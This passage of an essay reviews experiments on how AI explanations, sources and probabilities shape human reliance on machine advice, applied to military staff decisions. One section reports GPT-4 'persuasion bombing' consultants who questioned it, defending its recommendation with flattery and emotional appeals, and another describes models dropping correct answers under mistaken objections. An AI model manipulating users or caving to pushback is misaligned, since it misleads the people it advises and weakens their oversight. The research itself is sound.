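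Most of the harm came from wrongful rejections. Charles Ayoubi, a member of the team, gave the figures in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a submission that the experts rated highly, screeners followed the advice about 20% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and about 60% of the time if they also saw reasons.

That startling number calls for some caution. Ayoubi was speaking in round figures. The experiment had only 48 submissions, so GPT-4 can't have wrongly rejected very many, and a few unusually convincing paragraphs could account for much of the effect. The standard for a wrong rejection was also the opinion of a handful of experts, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

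Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a secondhand account of the 2026 version, reports that screeners agreed with roughly 75% of GPT-4's recommendations whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% when they couldn't see the recommendations at all. Total agreement alone would have hidden the problem, because the reasons changed which recommendations screeners followed. Screeners who saw reasons let fewer weak submissions through but turned away more good ones.

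If letting a bad case through is much worse than stopping a good one, as in fraud detection, an organization might want an aid whose reasons push people toward rejection. Such an aid is less attractive for a staff choosing among courses of action. When a captain discards a good plan early because the aid gave three fluent objections to it, the commander never sees the plan and cannot correct the mistake.

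The earlier version of the paper suggests that reasons have the most influence on matters of judgment. Some of GPT-4's grounds for rejection were objective, meaning that a screener could check them against facts in the submission, while others were subjective, meaning that they depended on judgment. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed GPT-4's advice 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. Reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. In the paragraph about Site B, the claim that the enemy does not expect a crossing is also a matter of judgment.

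Expertise offered little protection in that version, since the effects were similar for experts and volunteers. MIT Solve reports in *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* that AI help brought reviewers' decisions, especially novices', closer to the experts' ratings. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. MIT Solve uses such a tool and credits it with halving its screening time, so it has little reason to exaggerate this risk.

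### Where readers look

The 2026 version of Lane and colleagues' paper attributes the missing overrides to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the submission themselves. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded something similar directly, by tracking participants' eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's advice about a shift plan. When the screen showed explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan.

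Even so, explanations didn't significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Several participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but their behavior didn't show this. This is the clearest null result among the recent experiments, and it counts against any claim that reasons always increase reliance. It is only partly reassuring, because someone who stops looking at the plan may accept no more bad advice than before on an ordinary day, but later miss an error that was visible only in the plan.

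Mouse movements in the earlier version of Lane and colleagues' experiment suggest that some people did the opposite. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objective grounds for rejection overrode it more often, especially when they were shown its reasons. Looking closely may have made them skeptical, or they may have already disagreed and clicked to find evidence for their view. The clicks alone can't distinguish these explanations.

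Reasons can draw attention away from an error even when they are all true. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations of AI advice about chest X-rays and distinguished whether the explanation was correct from whether the advice was correct. When the two matched, explanations improved people's performance. When the explanation was correct but the advice was wrong, people were more likely to accept the wrong advice. The same could happen with the infrared weapon on a cloudy day if an operator checked each stated reason, found nothing wrong and approved the strike.

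When the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, people also performed worse. A staff that finds a mistake in an explanation may reject a sound recommendation along with it. Checking the explanation is therefore a separate task from checking the recommendation, though people who check the explanation can easily believe they have checked both.

### Confidence and the length of the explanation

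In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how confident people were in a model's answers. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who received explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy compared with the model's own confidence. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate.

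Length matters for military aids because it is easy to change. A developer can get a longer rationale by altering one line of instructions, and a customer comparing two products may well prefer the one that appears more thorough. In the Army laboratory's experiment, the neutral and persuasive explanations were similar in length, so length can't explain why the extremely persuasive ones didn't raise reliance further.

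Greater confidence doesn't always change a decision. An officer who was already going to approve a plan will approve it whether they are 70% or 90% confident. The extra confidence could still matter afterward, because an officer who is 90% confident is less likely to order a second reconnaissance flight or keep a reserve in case the plan fails.

Explanations can also improve people's understanding without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned technical explanations of an AI's predictions into short stories. About nine in ten general readers found the stories more convincing than the technical versions. The stories also helped readers understand the AI's reasoning much better, but did not change how much they agreed with its predictions.

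### How large the effects are

The experiments measured different things, and headlines about them tend to run those things together. The table below keeps accuracy, reliance and confidence apart.

| Task | Measure | Change after adding reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | Accuracy, right advice | +6.3 points |
| Prescriptions | Accuracy, wrong advice | −4.9 points |
| Prescriptions | Reliance, share of wrong advice given too much weight | +7.0 points |
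| Prescriptions | Confidence, wrong advice (scale of 0.2 to 1) | +0.046 |
| Income and grades | Accuracy | None detected |
| Income and grades | Reliance | Small rise with neutral reasons |
| Health proposals | Accuracy | Loss of the gain from bare recommendations |
| Health proposals | Reliance, wrongful rejections | About +40 points |
| Shift plans | Reliance and confidence | None detected |

The 40-point effect of reasons on wrongful rejections and the 4.9-point loss on prescriptions are closer in size when each is compared with what the reasons could have taken away. Before the medical students saw any reasons, wrong advice had already left them with only about 14 points on the right drug, and the reasons removed about a third of those. In the proposals experiment, screeners who saw no reasons resisted 80% of wrongful rejections, and reasons cut that share by half, to 40%.

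The task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A medical student knows some pharmacology and can reject a bad argument about cholesterol. A screener reviewing dozens of proposals can't look up in a textbook whether a clinic in a shipping container is a good idea, and a well-written objection may be the only analysis of it he reads.

The accuracy results range from a modest gain to a loss, depending largely on whether the person or the model is better at the task. GPT-4o was better at prescribing than the students, so getting them to follow its advice more often was bound to help on average. Greater acceptance does little for a reader who is as good as the aid, and it harms one who is better. A brigade staff is likely to be worse than a model at some tasks, such as adding up fuel for 40 vehicles, and better at others, such as judging whether a particular police chief will stay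 at his post. Always showing reasons, or never showing them, would be wrong for some of those tasks.

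## When reasons help a reader find the error

A language model's explanation can contain evidence against its own answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which researchers had a model explain why more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, which is false. The explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so a reader could work out that the share is just under 50%. The answer "yes" alone would not have given the reader those figures.

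The best argument for written reasons is that they give a reader more ways to find an error. A reader can test a bare number only against outside information, and many of the commanders in Vietnam had none that was reliable. A rationale makes several claims, and a reader may notice that any of them is wrong. The claims may contradict each other, like the two populations, or they may contradict the evidence, as when the log had no entry for the northward troop movement in the Site B paragraph. They may also contradict what the reader knows. An engineer who crossed the river last spring can dispute a written claim that the far bank will support tanks, but wouldn't see that claim if given only the number 0.62.

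In most of the experiments so far, adding reasons made people more willing to accept wrong advice or made no clear difference. But reasons have also helped people correct a model's errors, at least on verbal problems.

### Reasons for every option

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten four-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The students also saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers had picked the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students could choose a different answer from the model's, and they earned money for each correct answer. They were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw the model's answers in a different form.

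| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The middle column shows error recovery, so it leaves out students who rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one.

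Only the students who saw the model's reasons scored higher than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%. The other three groups would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Seeing the reasons raised accuracy by 24 points compared with seeing the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from less underreliance, as students accepted more right answers, and eight came from correcting more wrong ones.

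That eight-point gain is still the opposite of what Khanna and colleagues found with medical students, who did worse on wrong advice when it came with reasons. One difference is that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options, including the ones it rejected, so a student could compare the case for the model's choice with what it had written about the others. The Site B paragraph gives reasons for one crossing and doesn't mention the other two. Cohen and colleagues' experiment can't separate the benefit of having reasons from the benefit of having them for every option.

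Probabilities were little help here because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues had prompted the model for its confidence and could not compare the resulting figures with its internal scores. A commander who sees "95%" beside a recommendation may also be reading a figure that the model generated on request and that no one has checked against its internal scores.

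The improvement in error recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy. Each group had 80 chances to correct a wrong answer (20 students with four errors each). The students who saw reasons corrected 38, and those who saw only the answer corrected 22. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed across the four groups, but they print the same test statistic for accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. They compare pairs of groups only on accuracy. No group worked unaided, so it is also unclear how many of the four questions students would have solved by themselves. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

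### Words about shapes

Reasons did not help in this way when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of patterns with one missing, and 100 students had to work out the rule and choose the missing pattern from eight options. As before, each student had ten problems, and the AI got four wrong.

Students who worked alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it, but the differences among these groups could be due to chance. Error recovery was lowest with written reasons, at 16.2% (13 errors corrected in 80 chances), and highest with probabilities, at 37.5% (30 in 80). The differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance.

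The groups differed in more than the display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, produced both the answers and the written reasons. The probabilities came from DCNet, a program built for this kind of puzzle. They were often spread over several options, which warned students that an answer might be wrong in a way that ChatGPT-5's confident numbers had not. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would get six out of ten right. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in how tempting the wrong answers were.

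The students who saw written reasons corrected the fewest errors, but rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The mismatch was clearer in an earlier experiment, in which 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the program's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

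Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have performed with DCNet's probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer if the probabilities of its top two options differ by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students scored with the same probabilities, because it would have accepted nearly all the AI's right answers. But it would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31.2% compared with 37.5%), so a headquarters that adopted it for its accuracy would let a few more errors through.

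A plausible reason for the contrast between the two tasks is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to turn a phrase such as "the inner shape rotates" into a picture and hold it in mind while looking at the grid. The experiments can't confirm this, because the tasks, the models and the style of explanation all changed together.

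### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment that tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight two-choice factual questions using responses from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

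The d′ column applies the measure of discrimination described earlier to the overall shares.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

People shown only an answer accepted it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is mostly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers were the ones most people would have guessed.

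Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in all four of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't open them got the right answer 24.2% of the time. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Tasks took about two minutes when people opened a source and about one minute when they didn't.

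Sources also raised people's confidence, whether or not they looked at them, so a bad source is dangerous. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues expect that broken or irrelevant links would not help and might do harm. In a headquarters, a reference to a report that the reader isn't cleared to open would look like evidence, but the reader couldn't check it.

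Contradictions also helped readers somewhat. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. In another, the answer to whether skin or lungs contain more water was "skin", but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

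None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, which suggests that a contradiction is a good warning sign. Contradictions may be rarer outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues got their explanations by asking the model why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For wrong answers, the model produced a supporting case that sometimes included the true figures. A model that had the wrong population for Brazil would write a consistent explanation, and training on raters' approval can also remove contradictions.

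### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results fit together better if what matters is how much time, skill and access to evidence a reader needs to check a recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues made this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with help from an AI. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking a drawn path is quick, and a path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy. They made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves.

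In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because most explanations don't let the person verify the answer. An explanation may accurately list the factors behind a prediction and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

The account treats checking as a decision about costs and benefits. A reader who weighs them will check a recommendation if:

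p × d × L > c

Here p is how likely the reader thinks it is that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose an error in a fuel estimate would give a staff 180 minutes of extra work. The officer thinks there is a 10% chance of an error and a 90% chance that a check would find it, so he expects a check to save about 16 minutes. He will accept the estimate as it stands if checking means redoing it all, which takes 40 minutes, but he will check it if the aid shows its arithmetic and he can go through it in five.

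But reasons also affect p. If a smooth explanation persuades the officer that the chance of an error is only 2%, a check is worth about three minutes, and he won't spend five on it. The explanation has made checking quicker but also made it seem unnecessary. Whether the reasons help depends on which effect is larger, and a developer who improves the prose without making the claims easier to check only makes checking seem less necessary.

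Checks that look similar can also require very different amounts of effort. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot test in which 21 people reviewed an AI's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Six caught an error that they could see by comparing the advice with their own list of requirements, but only one caught an error that required comparing it with a source. The sample is too small for exact rates, but the second check added little more than opening a source and finding the relevant line.

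The LSAT questions were a favorable case on this account, because the argument was on the screen and a student could test each reason by rereading a few lines. A reader could find the contradiction about Brazil by dividing one number by another. The medical students in Wuhan also had each case in front of them, but they needed to know the pharmacology to catch a false claim about a drug, and many didn't. How hard an explanation is to check therefore depends on the reader as well as on the explanation.

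### A fuel estimate, an enemy's intent and a vehicle in a photograph

Reasons should help a staff most with calculations. Suppose an aid estimates that a convoy needs 2,400 liters of fuel. To check the bare number, a logistics officer has to find out how many vehicles are going, how much fuel they burn and how far they will drive. Now suppose the aid adds that 40 vehicles will burn 50 liters per 100 kilometers over 120 kilometers. The multiplication is correct, but the officer knows that the convoy has to come back, so the distance should be 240 kilometers and the fuel 4,800 liters. He finds the error in seconds because the reasons show him the inputs, which he already knew something about.

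The reasons won't expose an input that everyone gets wrong. If the road has turned to mud and the vehicles burn 70 liters per 100 kilometers, the line still looks sound, and the officer would have to ask a driver to find the error.

A claim about the enemy's intent is much harder to check. An aid might predict that the enemy will not counterattack because he is saving his armor to defend the capital. The staff cannot see the enemy commander's plans, so the explanation is no easier to verify than the prediction. But it may be more persuasive, because a motive makes an outcome seem more likely.

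Reasons about the enemy's intent can still help if they imply something the staff can observe. If the enemy is saving his armor for the capital, his tank transporters should be near the capital or on the roads toward it. If a drone finds them near the front instead, the staff has a reason to doubt the prediction. Finding them near the capital wouldn't prove the prediction right, because they might be there for repairs.

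When a system identifies an object in an image, as Maven does when it draws a box around a suspected missile launcher, the analyst usually has the best evidence on the screen already. If the image is clear, a paragraph describing the chassis length takes time to read and may draw the analyst's eyes away from the image. One specific feature, such as "four axles," could be useful because the analyst can count the axles. If the image is blurred, the analyst can't count them, and the words may suggest detail that the image doesn't contain. A second photograph from another angle would help more.

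Cohen and colleagues' puzzles are only weak evidence for this. Finding the rule in a set of abstract patterns is a different skill from recognizing a launcher, and an experienced image analyst knows more about vehicles than the students knew about the puzzles.

### Arguing with the aid

A commander can question a language model's reasons, as he can a major's, but he may be less likely to do so once the model has given him an explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta gave a right answer without sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time if there was no explanation and 28.2% of the time if there was one. Explanations reduced people's wish to ask more by about as much when the answer was wrong, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

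People also argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with what they believed was either an AI or another person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind because they thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or had a fixed one. An officer may argue harder over a plan with operational consequences than over when to exercise, but he might still give up sooner with a machine than with another officer.

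*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes the best-known study of people who challenged a model's advice. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it generally kept it and defended it more forcefully, a pattern Kellogg and her colleagues call "persuasion bombing." Its first replies added statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Some replies apologized for an error but treated it as minor,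 or agreed with the consultant's point and then returned to the original conclusion.

Walsh puts the number of participants in the study at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate the model's output, so most likely they were a subset of the 244 consultants in the wider experiment. The smaller number is the relevant one for claims about what happens when users push back.

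A captain at a headquarters might ask what evidence supports the aid's claim that Site B is lightly held. An aid that replied in the style of GPT-4 would thank him for the careful question and add a table comparing three sites on eight criteria. The table could be entirely new text, giving him more to read without adding any evidence to the original log entry, two drone passes and figure of 0.62.

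The study describes GPT-4's replies better than it measures their effect. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, or how many would have done so without arguing with GPT-4. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might defend an approach against a professor in the same way. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily at fault for standing by its recommendation when questioned, and we can't tell which consultants were overrelying on it.

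Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Its habits, such as the flattery, may not carry over to current models, but newer models are probably no less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Much of the advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

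Those systems had the task of persuading people, so the results don't show that a current model will defend a wrong recommendation when an officer questions it. They do suggest what the officer would face if it did. A staff captain can't check 20 new claims in the time a model takes to write them. According to the verification-cost account, every further round of argument adds to the work of checking the recommendation, unless the reply points to something he can look up.

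Questioning ChatGPT also didn't help much in a small study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people used it to answer factual and mathematical questions. After a first attempt, they tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources, asking how confident the model was or telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, participants gave the same answer both times. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both attempts, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled at each square, and learned from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

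An aid can also ask its user questions. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, with 180 people, some participants answered two questions about their preferences before they received advice. They then spent less time reviewing the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it broke a requirement they had been given. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the advice that a question had covered. A commander might tell an aid that he values surprise over speed and receive a plan that achieves surprise but exceeds his fuel limit. Because the plan matches his preference, he may assume that it also stays within the limit.

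### Giving way to a mistaken objection

A model can also err by abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, which makes it less predictable than a model that never changes its answer. Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found language models changing their answers when challenged. Users can easily mistake this for open-mindedness. A colonel who wrongly believes that a bridge is down may tell the aid so and receive a well-written apology and a new plan that avoids the bridge.

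This seems to conflict with the study of the consultants, but the same model could behave differently on the two tasks. GPT-4's replies to the consultants often conceded a point while keeping the conclusion, which is harder to do on a factual question with two possible answers. It may also matter whether the user gives an argument, such as "the bridge was destroyed on Tuesday", or only asks "are you sure?"

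A test therefore has to include both good and bad objections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models accept corrections when they are wrong and hold their position against misleading arguments when they are right. If a test included only one kind of objection, a model could get a perfect score by always giving way to good ones or never giving way to bad ones, without being able to tell them apart.

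An aid that changes its answer when questioned can mislead an officer, even if it is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose an aid is right 90 times in 100, and an officer asks "are you sure?" after every recommendation. If the aid changes 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it will change 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones in every 100 recommendations.

| | Kept | Changed |
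|---|---|---|
| Originally right (90) | 63 | 27 |
| Originally wrong (10) | 4 | 6 |

Of the 33 recommendations that changed, 27 had been right. An officer who took a change as a sign that he had caught an error would be wrong more than four times out of five. If he adopted all the new answers, the aid's accuracy would fall from 90% to at most 69%, which it would reach only if all six of the changed wrong answers became right. Of the 67 recommendations that did not change when questioned, 63 were correct, or 94%, slightly above the original 90%.

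Newer models may be better or worse than this, and a developer can find out with little effort. The developer would take recommendations already known to be right or wrong, raise sound and unsound objections to each, and count how often the aid changes its answer in each case. Results for GPT-4 or for models from 2025 are a poor guide to an aid that a headquarters buys in 2026, especially since the developer's instructions to the model can make it more or less likely to change its answer.

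An officer can avoid much of the problem by asking the aid for evidence instead of asking it to reconsider. If he asks "Are you sure about Site B?", the aid is likely to defend its answer or back down, regardless of the state of the far bank. If he asks "Which report shows that Site B is lightly held, and when was it made?", he can check the answer in the log. The entry, if it is there, will show him the 0.62 and the nine hours.

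## Evidence from cadets, officers and recent military use

A medical student in Wuhan lost a small payment for accepting a wrong drug recommendation from GPT-4o, whereas officers who accept a wrong target may kill the wrong people. Officers also have training that the student lacked, and often have less time. Researchers have tested how cadets and officers respond to a machine's verdict or to a probability, but there is much less evidence on how they respond to written reasons.

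### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had either seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, some with a key feature hidden.

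In most rounds, participants then received a verdict from an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A note described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. Participants could keep their first answer or switch, and they switched after 23% of the verdicts.

A switch can correct a mistake or create one, so this rate doesn't measure overreliance. The experiment also made right and wrong verdicts about equally common, which participants didn't know. Because each question had two possible answers, the advice was no better than a coin flip, and a participant who ignored every verdict would have lost nothing on average.

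Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people switched depended on their background in AI, which was scored from knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people nearer the middle and 16% for people with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

In the same study, knowing more about AI seems to have helped people who had done poorly during practice choose when to follow its advice. Among them, the share of switches that fixed a mistake instead of making one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

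### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many U.S. Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
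| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The study's summary tables list higher switching rates, 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference. The ratio between the cadets' and the public's rates is similar in both sets of figures.

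The study's best-known result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals must include rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 errors in 516 rounds. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the whole group had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The table's figures of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public come from a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, in which cadets still did better by a factor of about two.

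Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would be a lot of underreliance. But this figure is a poor guide to how often cadets turned down good advice, because the study counts people as following the aid only if they switched their answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and then got the same answer from the aid had no reason to switch. The 229 rejections recorded for cadets cover nearly all the rounds in which the advice could have been right. Cadets who scored 77% in practice can't have started out wrong in nearly all of those rounds, so the rejections probably include many cases in which cadets agreed with the aid.

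Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education, which includes training in AI, makes cadets better judges of machine advice. The cadets did know more about AI, and they were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But in the analysis of wrong advice, neither people's AI background nor their trust in AI predicted whether they followed it, so the cadets' advantage may have come from something other than what they had learned about AI.

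Skill at the task may also explain the gap. The young public scored 52% in practice, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had little judgment of their own for the machine's advice to override. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

The groups also differed in ways the analysis did not adjust for. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reasonably argue that the aircraft task doesn't date, but people's expectations of an AI adviser may have changed. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate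 AI, study finds*, 2026) that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

### A label that cadets believed

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the note described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the note. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, since a well-tested aid should be trusted more.

In this experiment, extensively tested advisers gave wrong verdicts as often as the others, so the cadets who relied on the note about testing gained nothing by it. They can't be blamed, because they had no way to check the testing. But the note, a single sentence that had nothing to do with the aircraft in the picture, nearly doubled their readiness to change their answers. A headquarters that tells its officers an aid has passed extensive tests should expect a similar effect, whether or not the tests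 covered the kind of decision the officers face.

That sentence is also the closest thing in the study to a written reason. Defense One calls the aid a chatbot, but participants saw only a one-line verdict and the note about testing. If the aid had added "because the wing tips are square," a cadet could have caught the error in an easy round by checking the wing tips. In a hard round, with the wing tips hidden, he couldn't have checked the reason and might have believed it.

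### Shoot or don't shoot

Australian researchers found that machine advice had no effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short film clips each. In every clip a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the trainee, who controlled a remote weapon, decided whether to shoot. Some clips had no labels, and others had labels like those from image-recognition software, some of which were wrong.

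Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and a correct label on the camera could have prevented some of those mistakes.

Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them. The researchers also suspect that people prefer to trust their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only labels on objects the trainees could see for themselves, which are the easiest kind of output to check.

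### "Likely" and 65 percent

The most senior participants in any of these experiments read briefings that people might have written. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, recruited 407 national security officials at two military colleges. Most were American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials.

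Participants read briefings on proposed operations, such as a raid to free three aid workers held hostage in Syria. Half the briefings stated the odds in words and half in numbers, but the text was otherwise the same. In one version of the raid, it was "likely," or 65% likely, that the hostages were at a certain compound, and "very likely," or 80% likely, that special forces could rescue them alive if they were there. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

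Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numerical estimates embolden decision makers. Critics had long warned that they would, and that figures look more scientific than they are, much as the Air Force's 11.7% made guesswork in Laos look like measurement. In the Air University experiment, which tested only the raid, average support for it was 5.33 when officials read words and 4.52 when they read numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

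The results from the National War College were weaker. Support for that same version of the raid fell by a similar amount, 0.92 points, but the average drop across all the scenarios was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Numbers therefore made officers more cautious in some cases and did not make them bolder, on average, in any. The scenarios had no right answers, so the results don't show whether the caution was wise.

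Arithmetic may explain some of this. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers get them out. The chances of these are 65% and 80%, so the raid has a 52% chance of success. An officer who sees the numbers can work this out, but one who reads "likely" and "very likely" has only two encouraging phrases that can't be multiplied.

The experiment is relevant to language models because they can turn numbers into words, as in the Site B paragraph, where "confirms" replaced 0.62. It suggests that such a change can affect a colonel's decision even when the rest of the text stays the same. It doesn't show the effect of adding reasons, because both versions of the briefing gave the same reasons.

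Officers were less careful with numbers they produced themselves. In a second experiment, officials at the National War College estimated the chances that various statements were true, including one that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from a list of phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Excluding the weakest quarter of the group reduced the difference to 5%.

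Training may help with this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved the performance of 1,894 national security officials. That is encouraging for judgments about uncertainty, but brief practice with probabilities may not help an officer recognize when a well-written argument is wrong.

### Machine-written plans in wargames

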